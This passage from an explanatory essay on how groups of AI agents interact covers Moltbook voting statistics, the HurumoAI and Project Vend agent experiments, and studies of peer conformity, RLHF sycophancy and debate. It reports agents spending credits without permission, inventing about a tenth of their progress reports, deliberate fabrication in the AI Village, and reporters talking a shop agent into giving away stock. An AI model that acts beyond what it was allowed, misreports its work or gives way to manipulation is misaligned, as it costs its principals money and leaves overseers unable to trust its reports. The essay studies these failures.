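The votes suggest that they did. Posts received about 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, an approval rate of 99.4 per cent, slightly higher than in the Claude town. But the approval rate counts only votes cast, and almost no one on Moltbook voted. More than half of the posts and 97 per cent of the comments got no upvotes.

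Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a trained classifier to judge how comments related to what they answered. Its main result was that most comments, 65 per cent, neither supported nor opposed what they answered. It found support in 34 per cent of cases and conflict in 0.01 per cent. The figure for conflict seems implausibly low. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, found that 7.5 per cent of responses to posts containing attacks were warnings or reports. The classifier was trained on human debates and may miss the ways agents disagree.

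Word overlap gives a similar result, but it needs careful interpretation. Zerhoudi and colleagues divide the number of distinct words that a comment and its post share by the number of distinct words in the two together. They report an average of 0.69 per cent in one place and 3.2 per cent in another for what appears to be the same comparison. Short comments score low on this measure even when all their words come from the post. If all ten words of a comment appear in a post with a hundred distinct words, the overlap is still only 10 per cent. A better test is whether a comment resembles its own post more than it resembles other messages. Holtz measured an average overlap of 4.1 per cent between messages sampled from the whole site, so comments may have been no closer to the posts they answered than to other messages. The two studies prepared their text differently, so this comparison is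 suggestive at best.

#### Repetition and influence

Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1 per cent of all messages. Several of these templates advertised cryptocurrency. Another, which appeared 1,557 times, began "this hits different" and claimed that the agent had been thinking about the same thing. This is a clear example of empty endorsement, but it is also large-scale copying, which differs from the gradual drift into repetition between two models in a closed conversation.

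Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, looked beyond exact copies and classed 47.9 per cent of comments as low in substance, which includes social pleasantries, promotion and replies that address a post without adding information. They trace much of the site's discussion to what OpenClaw places in an agent's context: its identity file, its instructions and whatever the platform shows it. An agent with no lasting memory of its peers has little basis for a relationship with them.

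Influence on the site was also weak and short-lived. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that no agents became lasting leaders and that agents who interacted did not grow more alike. Feedback from other agents had little effect on what they wrote. The agents produced supportive-looking comments without being noticeably persuaded by one another, which is close to the opposite of conformity.

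Many accounts, though, may have been simple scripts rather than agents. Dube and colleagues found that the most active 1 per cent of accounts produced 76 per cent of all posts and comments. The busiest account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined acted 58,995 times, typically 0.012 seconds apart, which is too fast for a language model to read a post and write a reply. The site-wide averages therefore partly describe the behaviour of scripts.

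The studies disagree about how many accounts were secretly working together. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and numbered names, in 13.7 per cent of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, because almost every linked account on X (formerly Twitter) controlled just one agent. But in their data, 71 per cent of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have created many of them. The evidence for coordination therefore seems stronger than the evidence against it.

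#### What happened when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes. Strict limits worked immediately. In February, for example, the site capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4.

The most relevant change came around 1 March, when agents received a new checklist that made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority. It also included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. The number of posts fell by 48 per cent, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part barely changed, going from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. After the checklist instructed agents to upvote what they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent,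 while the share of posts with an upvote fell.

The new instructions made the site quieter, but there is little sign that they made the interaction less hollow. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignore general advice and carry out explicit steps, but an explicit instruction to reply had no visible effect on replying. Their account of the absent authors is also inconsistent, because they list the problem both among those that better instructions could fix and among those that come from the underlying models.

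The test was weak. It covers only four days after the change, and the "before" period may include several days under the new checklist, because the dividing line, 5 March, is the date of an archived copy. A longer series could still show that authors started coming back.

### HurumoAI and the company outing

Evan Ratliff, a journalist, created the company HurumoAI for his podcast *Shell Game*. He told Scientific American that all of its employees and co-founders except him were AI agents. Newser, summarising his article in Wired, reports that he built the agents on the commercial platform Lindy.AI and that they could communicate by email, Slack, text and phone. Their product was Sloth Surf, an app meant to procrastinate online on the user's behalf.

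The best-known episode began when Ratliff joked about a company offsite. R&D World reports that the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and spent $30 of credits before he shut them down. Futurism adds that they did the planning in his absence and without his permission. It traces the story to Ratliff's own article and podcast, so these reports all depend on his account.

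The episode fits the definition of agreement without progress well, since the agents were planning a trip that none of them could take. But they may have taken a joke from their boss as an instruction and had no rule for when to stop, rather than giving way to one another. A transcript of the episode would help distinguish these explanations, and a transcript of an ordinary working day would show whether the agents usually behaved like this.

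Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) reports that the agents did complete some work: they designed a logo, built a website and eventually released an AI service. Anyone can check whether a website exists, but the agents' own progress reports were unreliable. Ratliff estimated that about 10 per cent of what they told him was invented. Once an agent had made something up, it was stored in the agent's memory, and the agent later treated it as fact.

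### The manager of Anthropic's shop

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs have run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office since 2025, with an agent called Claudius as the shopkeeper. In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because it kept giving customers discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. The two agents talked in their own Slack channel.

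The manager was very agreeable. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but authorised about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89 per cent. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Some of those refunds may have been deserved, and we can't tell which from the approval rate.

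Anthropic's staff also sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night. In the exchange Anthropic published, the agents congratulate each other on "eternal transcendence" and the "ultimate final" completion of their mission. One agent puts the duration at 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this is its own figure. Anthropic doesn't report how many nights this happened or what share of the agents' messages were like this.

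The shop nevertheless went from regular losses to few loss-making weeks. Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the manager. It gives more credit to better tools and to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. This is plausible, but the company changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can separate their effects. An otherwise identical shop without a manager would have been more informative.

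According to Anthropic, the manager failed because both agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. For example, neither agent saw any problem with a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the manager called the idea brilliant. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent with a separate job, designing and ordering merchandise, was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles.

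The arrangement did worse when outsiders tested it. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to an account in To Vima. But the reporters were trying to break the system, and it failed because agents yielded to people more than to one another.

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has since begun running a shop and a café in which a lead agent directs other agents responsible for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. The shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. These are real changes that an observer can verify, and they suggest that having a manager agent doesn't in itself prevent progress.

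### How often does it happen?

These cases are not enough to answer that. They are observations without proper controls, and most of them became known because they are funny or alarming. A podcast has little reason to cover two hours in which agents fixed a website without incident, and a company describing a year of running a shop will naturally include the night its agents discussed eternity.

Tekofsky rightly calls events in the AI Village existence proofs, because they show that a behaviour can occur but not how common it is. The agents worked on sixteen goals in 2025 for 20 to 80 hours each, for a total of 320 to 1,280 hours. The eight hours lost to the contact list are a small part of that, but we don't know how many less memorable hours the agents lost in the same way. Each model also had only one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5, for example, recorded so many interface errors that it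 came to expect them, and a fresh copy might have behaved differently.

A search of the Village's chat and action logs for plans that several agents endorsed and none started would give a first estimate of how common agreement without progress is among agents with real tools. The Village team has already done a similar search to find out how often agents deliberately deceived people. It reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so.

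## Why does an agent give way to its peers?

An agent may give way because training on human preferences rewarded agreement, because it already tended to repeat claims in its context before that training, or because a peer's argument convinced it. Many researchers blame preference training, but it can't be the whole explanation, since models that never had it usually give way at least as often as models that did. Arguments also matter, although it can be hard to tell whether an agent was persuaded or was merely being agreeable.

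### Do peers cause the change at all?

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it anyway on a second look, or the longer prompt might have confused it. *The Cost of Consensus* tests for both possibilities.

In each trial, ten copies of one small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. The most common final answer became the team's answer. The researchers compared three kinds of revision:

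- In *debate*, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
- In *isolated self-correction*, each agent saw only its own previous answer, with the same request to revise it.
- In the *noise* condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of maths word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The last column of the table shows how often an agent with the right answer switched to a wrong one after reading its peers' responses. The other figures show the team's accuracy.

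| Questions | Model | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Right answers dropped in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% |
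| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% |

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama weren't statistically significant. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens per problem: 17,401 to 28,631, compared with 5,335 to 12,831 for self-correction. (The paper gives the lower ratio as 2.1, which doesn't match its totals.) Most of the extra tokens were input, because each agent read the reasoning of nine others in every round of revision.

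The 70 per cent figure for Ministral probably doesn't reflect agents giving way to their peers, although it looks like the most dramatic case. In that setting, agents adopted their peers' most common answer only 26.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the study, and they agreed with one another less than agents working alone did. Ministral lost 28 percentage points in debate, but it also lost 17 when it only read about unrelated problems. It seems to have been bad at maths when given a long prompt, regardless of who wrote the prompt.

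Qwen is a better example of conformity. On GSM-Hard, 83.5 per cent of its agents ended up on the same answer in debate, compared with 73.0 per cent in isolation, and the team was less accurate. Two peers had nearly as much influence as nine. Even so, Qwen agents corrected 18.8 per cent of their wrong answers and dropped only 6.9 per cent of their right ones, so the peers did not simply mislead them. Some agents would have dropped right answers without any peers, but these rates cover only debate and don't show how many.

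Peers change agents' answers, but for these models the exchange wasn't worthwhile. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes the conformity to preference training, but it tested only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show what their training contributed.

### How training on human preferences can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then tune it to follow instructions, and many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the model towards responses that people prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this can make a model more sycophantic:

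1. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Some choose the response that agrees with the user, perhaps because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake.
2. A separate reward model learns to score responses so that its scores, r, predict these choices. In the most common version, the odds that people choose response A over response B are e^(r(A) − r(B)).
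3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 60 per cent of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward model has to score agreement about 0.41 higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the model's odds of agreement by 1.5. If the model agreed with the false belief 20 per cent of the time before training, it will agree 27 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 65 per cent when β is 5.

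By the same formula, RLHF has no effect if the model never agreed with the false belief before training, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. If people prefer responses that correct the user, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but correcting the user scored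 higher on most of the prompts tested.

All of this concerns users, and applying it to peers requires a further assumption. A chat model reads its input as a series of turns, each labelled as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool. If the harness puts a peer's message in the user's turn, the format doesn't distinguish the peer from the user the model learned to please. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) hypothesize, but don't test, that this kind of compliance towards users may lead models to adopt other agents' answers.

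### Models that never learned to please anyone

The obvious test is to put the same pressure on a base model, which has had only pretraining. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, did this with four families of small models. They took multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy and kept those that the model answered correctly and with high confidence when asked alone. They then added messages in which three other models argued for the same wrong answer, followed by a statement that all three agreed. The messages were written in advance, so the models did not debate each other.

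In the study's main result, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the main model studied, flips from right to wrong on 44 to 98 per cent of questions. The lower figure matches the result for a single impatient user with no peers. Across all the main conditions, the rate ran from 10 per cent to almost 100. The researchers measured flips from the model's internal state rather than its answers. They counted a flip when that state, just before answering, was closer to the model's usual state for the wrong answer than for the right one. This is a reasonable stand-in, but the percentages are best read as approximate.

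The important comparison is with base models. The table shows the flip rate when the peers' messages were placed in the user's turn and when they were placed in the model's own turns, as if the model had written them.

| Model family | User's turn: base | User's turn: tuned | Own turns: base | Own turns: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100% |
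| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

Each figure covers the questions that the version in that column knew, and the base models knew fewer. On questions that both versions knew, the base model flipped at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral. The 12 comparisons include a third way of presenting the messages.

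Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pretraining causes the vulnerability and that later training partly reduces it. I think this conclusion is right but leaves out two complications.

A base model continues text, and the prompts ended with the words "The correct answer is (". If the text has just stated three times that the answer is A, the model will most likely continue with A. One of the study's results supports this explanation. A single sentence stating that the wrong option was correct, with no peers or arguments, flipped the tuned Llama model's answer 64 per cent of the time, more often than the impatient user did. Copying may explain much of the apparent deference to peers, and it isn't obvious that a model which copies a sentence has given way to anyone in the sense that matters for a society of agents.

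The comparison is also complicated because a tuned model has usually had both instruction tuning and RLHF. Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, while Kumarappan and Mujoo compared a model before and after both kinds of training. Both results can be right if instruction tuning makes a model more resistant to peers and RLHF then makes it less so. Putting the same peer pressure on a model before tuning, after instruction tuning, and after RLHF would settle this. For now, the evidence counts against the claim that preference training creates the tendency to give way to peers, but doesn't establish whether preference training strengthens it.

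### Does it matter where the message appears?

Wrong answers did the least damage when they appeared in the user's turn, which suggests that agents don't give way mainly because their peers look like users. The tuned Llama model's flip rate was 76 per cent when the wrong answers were in the user's turn, and 98 per cent when they were in the model's own turns or in the output of a tool. All four tuned models flipped more often when the messages were in their own turns than in the user's.

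The user's turn still played a part in these tests, because it contained the line saying that all three models agreed. But even without that line, the flip rates were 70 per cent for the model's own turns and 81 per cent for the tool. The rate was only 36 per cent when the arguments came in the user's turn without that line or the peers' names. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the idea that an agent treats a peer like a user. It also suggests that an agent may be more likely to give way when it receives its peers' messages through a tool than when it receives them as chat.

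Kumarappan and Mujoo also used activation patching to find where in the model the peers' influence takes effect. This method runs the model twice, once on the question alone and once with the peers' messages, and copies the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second. If this restores the right answer, the peers' messages had already corrupted the model's internal state by that layer.

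In the tuned Llama model, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Copying it at layer 14 restored part of the lost probability of the right answer, and copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97 per cent. High recovery is expected at late layers, because copying the state at the last layer would restore the answer by construction. The point where recovery begins and the point where it levels off show that nearly all the damage happens in a narrow band in the middle of the model. The tuned Mistral model had the same band.

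The wrong answer takes over well before the last layer, which fits poorly with the idea that the agent works out the right answer and then hides it to be polite. The patching results give some support to the idea that peers and users influence the model in similar ways, because the same band of layers was involved when a single user insisted on a wrong answer to a question that needed calculation. But finding where the influence acts doesn't tell us which stage of training produced it. The patching results come only from tuned models. For base models, the evidence is that the wrong answer overtakes the right one at roughly the same layers.

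### Were the agents persuaded?

Debate is meant to change an agent's answer through good arguments. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025, EPJ Data Science) argue that something like this explains why agents converge. In their simulated debates over several rounds, groups consistently moved towards agreement, but agents more readily accepted opinions that were more agreeable relative to the way the discussion was framed. Many of the arguments were fallacious, and the fallacies had a measurable influence, especially those of relevance and credibility.

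These results only partly separate persuasion from sycophancy. The agents accept some opinions and resist others, which is good evidence against the crudest form of sycophancy, where an agent agrees with whoever spoke last. But their drift towards opinions that suit the framing could be similar to sycophancy, with agents deferring to the framing instead of to a user. The role of fallacies is also ambiguous. In an argument from credibility, the reason to accept a view is who holds it, so an agent that falls for one has been persuaded but has also been sycophantic by most definitions.

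A cleaner test keeps the peers' answer the same and varies the arguments. Kumarappan and Mujoo did this with unnamed sources in the user's turn:

| What the tuned Llama model read | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 10% |
| A claim that three models agree, with no arguments | 30% |
| Strong arguments | 36% |
| Weak arguments and a claim that all three sources agree | 46% |
| Strong arguments and a claim that all three sources agree | 81% |

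Strong arguments flipped more than three times as many answers here as weak ones, and the true difference may be larger, because about one in six of the supposedly strong arguments accidentally supported the right answer. But a claim of agreement had almost as much effect as the arguments, and the two together had a much larger effect than either alone. When the messages came in the model's own turns or from a tool, the quality of the arguments hardly mattered. Even when the researchers had asked for almost nonsensical reasoning, it flipped at least 93 per cent of answers.

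The number of opponents also matters in a way that persuasion doesn't easily explain. With four named peers in the user's turn, 13 per cent of answers flipped when three peers were wrong and one was right, and 80 per cent flipped when all four were wrong. In a similar test with three peers, one that stated the right answer without giving reasons still provided most of the same protection, so the model seems to have responded mainly to whether any peer disagreed with the others, rather than to the quality of its argument.

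### When weaker peers pull down stronger ones

If agents gave way only to good arguments, a stronger model should usually bring a weaker one up to its level. Wynn and colleagues tested this with groups of three, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The groups debated questions on common sense (CommonSenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K) for two rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after the debate.

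| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |

Replacing one Llama agent with a weaker Mistral agent roughly doubled the damage done by debate, even though the two remaining Llama agents could outvote the Mistral agent. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect was small enough to be noise, so a majority of stronger agents isn't always at risk.

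Across ten groups and three sets of questions, debate lowered accuracy in 21 cases and raised it in 9. A group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on MMLU, but its score after debate was 63.4 per cent, still well below the 82.6 per cent that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

Wynn and colleagues describe their examples as sycophantic, but the transcripts suggest at least two different processes. In one transcript, GPT-4o-mini correctly worked out a question about rolling a die. After reading its peers' responses, it decided that the chance of rolling a second even number was one in three instead of one in two, and its answer became wrong. It seems to have adopted bad reasoning from its peers. In another transcript, the question was what else a concert hall could be used for. The agent changed its answer from "theater" to "university building", saying that this reflected the wider range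 of uses another agent had emphasised. Nothing in that reply shows that the first answer was wrong. The agent mostly seems to have been accommodating its peer's view.

The design can't show how common each process is, because no group of agents revised their answers alone. Agents were also instructed to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer, which may have encouraged them to change something.

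### Splitting the difference

Agents sometimes settle somewhere in the middle instead of giving way to a peer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents tasks from research on human teams. In one task, the team spent four rounds discussing how to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking.

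Telling the teams who the expert was made no real difference. Their error was 79 per cent higher than the expert's when nobody told them and 82 per cent higher when the instructions named the expert. Human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier studies that the researchers cite.

One transcript shows how this happened. A non-expert was happy to place a portable heating unit seventh. The expert disagreed and explained that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon, in temperature-controlled suits. Another non-expert replied that the expert had made valid points and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

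Pappu and colleagues had a language model classify such turns. On the Moon task, teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert (compromise correlated at 0.55 with the gap between team and expert), and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better (−0.44). Teams also tended to do worse when the expert accommodated the others. The same pattern appeared in one of the other two tasks but wasn't statistically significant in the third. These are correlations, so a difficult discussion might have produced both the compromises and the errors.

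Compromise can be worse than either original position. If Dee knows that the river bank is soft at the planned site and wants to build the bridge 100 metres upstream, a team that chooses the midpoint will build it 50 metres upstream, where the bank may be just as soft.

This result doesn't fit well with a simple theory of deference, which would predict that agents yield to a named authority. The agents seem instead to have given every speaker some weight. The gap between team and expert grew with team size, as it would under averaging, because one expert is a smaller share of eight voices than of two. Averaging would also explain why a single saboteur did little damage in another of Pappu and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that training models to be agreeable is partly responsible, but they note that they didn't test any base models.

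The paper's best-known figures, shortfalls of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent on five standard AI benchmarks, come from teams that weren't told who the expert was, although the paper says the shortfalls occurred even when teams were told. The figures also compare each team with an ideal that no actual agent achieved, one that gets nearly every question right if at least one member does. Teams that were told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The single model didn't have the advantage of that hint, but the result shows that agents can make some use of expertise when the answer is a choice and not a ranking that they can average.

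### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one thing at a time:

| Change | If preference training is the cause | If pretraining is the cause | If persuasion is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a base model | It gives way less | It gives way as much | It gives way if it can follow the argument |
| Replace good arguments with bad ones | Little changes | Little changes | The agent gives way less |
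| Ask the agent again in private, with the peers' messages still in its memory | It tends to return to its own answer | It keeps the peers' answer | It keeps the peers' answer if the argument was good |

The first test's results favour pretraining as the explanation. The second test's results favour persuasion when messages come in the user's turn, but count against it when they come elsewhere. There is probably more than one cause, and the mix seems to vary with the model and with how the harness presents the messages. The third test would be especially useful in a simulated society. If Dee endorses the bridge site in the meeting but still says in private that the bank is too soft, the other agents have not persuaded her.

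Most experiments so far are short debates or single exchanges about questions with known answers, and most use models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. An agent in a society remembers its peers for days, can often check claims by looking at its surroundings, and spends much of its time on plans that have no correct answer. Its memory of its peers and its ability to check claims might make it more independent.

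The third could make it more agreeable. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training has little effect on a model that is already sure of its answer and a much larger effect on one that is undecided. An agent is more likely to be undecided when choosing a plan for the coming week than when recalling a fact. Agents might therefore give way more readily on plans than these debates suggest, although so far this is only an extrapolation from a theory about users.

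## How can a group reach consensus without better answers?

A group can reach consensus because its members copy whichever option is ahead, or because they all favoured the same option before anyone spoke. Either way, their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right. In one mathematical model, agents amplify any lead, whatever produced it. In another, they treat one another's answers as evidence, but their average accuracy doesn't improve.

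### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two options with meaningless names, such as k and z. Half the agents started with each option. At each step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. The prompt called the others its "friends" but didn't ask it to agree with them.

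The agent's choice depended on the lead, m: the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. A 55–45 split gives m = 0.1, and unanimity gives m = 1 or −1. For all but one of the ten models tested, the probability P that an agent chose the first option roughly followed this formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is S-shaped, staying close to its input when the input is small and leveling off at 1 and −1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. An agent chooses between the two options with equal probability when β = 0 and always joins the majority when β is very large.

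To see where this leads, suppose that a large group updates all at once instead of one agent at a time. The new lead is then 2P − 1, which gives a simple rule for each round:

m(t+1) = tanh(βm(t))

| Round | Split when β = 1.5 | Split when β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55–45 | 55–45 |
| 1 | 57–43 | 54–46 |
| 3 | 66–34 | 53–47 |
| 5 | 79–21 | 52–48 |
| 10 | 93–7 | 51–49 |
| In the long run | 93–7 | 50–50 |

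For a small lead, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so each round multiplies the lead by roughly β. Leads therefore grow when β is above 1 and die out when it is below 1.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. If β is 1.5 and 55 of 100 agents initially want to build a bridge at a particular site, about 93 will end up supporting that site, whether the ground there is firm or soft. The group may well settle on the right answer, but only because that answer was ahead at the start, when a vote would have picked it too.

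### Why large groups split

A 93–7 split still falls short of unanimity. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when β = ½ ln N, so a force of β = 1.5 is enough for about 20 agents to reach unanimity. De Marzo and colleagues find the same threshold by studying random fluctuations in the lead. Above the threshold, the time to unanimity grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, while below it the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never reaches unanimity.

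Larger groups therefore need a stronger force to reach consensus, but for most models the measured force became weaker as the group grew. It falls below the required force at a critical size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents split into factions whenever they failed to agree. The factions kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together, and one with 25 members agreed quickly. The models' performance on simple counting tasks hardly changed with the length of the list, so the agents probably didn't just lose count.

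This study was the subject of the August 2026 news stories about 1,000 agents agreeing on a meaningless choice, such as Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The final version appeared that year in Science Advances, according to *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo. The evidence for the 1,000-agent result is limited. In the preprint, the coordination time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers infer that 1,000 agents can coordinate because the measured force was still above the threshold at that size.

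GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception to the formula, as its agents went slightly against the majority when the lead was small. De Marzo later told Öz that every model follows the same law, which is a little stronger than the preprint's claim.

The force was measured among agents that had no reason to prefer k to z and no information except the list of choices. Following the majority under those conditions is hardly a failure of judgement, and it doesn't show that an agent would abandon an answer it had reason to believe. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo warned against reading the result as evidence that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

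### When agents prefer one option

The options needed meaningless names because agents often prefer some names to others. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes", and the formula no longer fitted even after the researchers randomly swapped the labels. This preference was for a word rather than any particular proposal, but agents that vote on proposals may still lean towards approval before they see any votes. That would raise approval rates in a simulated town even if the agents didn't influence each other.

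A preference can also pull against the majority force. The standard way to include one, from the physics of magnets, is to add a constant h:

m(t+1) = tanh(βm(t) + h)

Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.1 in favour of the right option. An agent that sees an even split will then choose the right option 55 per cent of the time. If 55 per cent of the group starts on the wrong option, the group settles on the right one. But if 65 per cent starts on the wrong option, that share rises to about 90 per cent and stays there, even though every member would lean towards the right option if the group were evenly split.

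Something like this seems to happen with real models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up preprint by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. By Dolan's account, simulated groups of 50 often got stuck for long periods on a position that went against their members' own preferences. A few stubborn agents could push a whole group into this state, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed them.

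### Debate as a fair bet

The agents in these experiments saw only one another's choices. Agents in a debate also have a question to answer, and each peer's answer might be useful evidence. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, this exchange does not change the agents' expected accuracy.

Their proof shows that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. Each bet raises or lowers the total, but the expected change is zero.

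In the model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. (The technical name is a Dirichlet distribution.) A round of debate has two steps:

1. Each agent gives an answer, choosing each colour with a probability equal to its share of the balls.
2. Each agent adds one ball to its urn for every answer it hears, including its own.

Suppose five identical agents each start with an urn containing three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each agent has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly, so each urn gains, on average, three right balls and two wrong ones. Six of its ten balls are then right, which is still 60 per cent. In general, if a fraction p of the s balls in an urn are right and the agent hears n answers, the expected new fraction is (ps + pn)/(s + n), which equals p.

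Individual debates don't follow the average, though. If all five agents happen to answer correctly, the share of right balls rises to 80 per cent. If only one does, it falls to 40 per cent. The next round starts from the new share. Some groups drift towards the right answer and others away from it, and the agents within each group become more alike. In this example, the chance that two agents give the same answer rises from 52 per cent before the debate to 54 per cent after one round and about 58 per cent in the long run. The average agent's chance of being right stays at 60 per cent, so the model produces agreement without any gain in accuracy.

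If five independent agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 68 per cent of the time. If the same agents debate for one round before voting, the figure falls to 67 per cent, because they have all heard the same answers and so tend to be right or wrong together.

This advantage disappears when most agents are wrong. If there are two options and each agent is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time. Voting amplifies whatever the agents tend to believe, so, like the majority force, it helps only if the right answer is the most common one at the start.

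### What happened when models debated

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. All five agents ran on the same small model. The table gives average accuracy for debates in which each agent read all the others' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
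| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| A vote with no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

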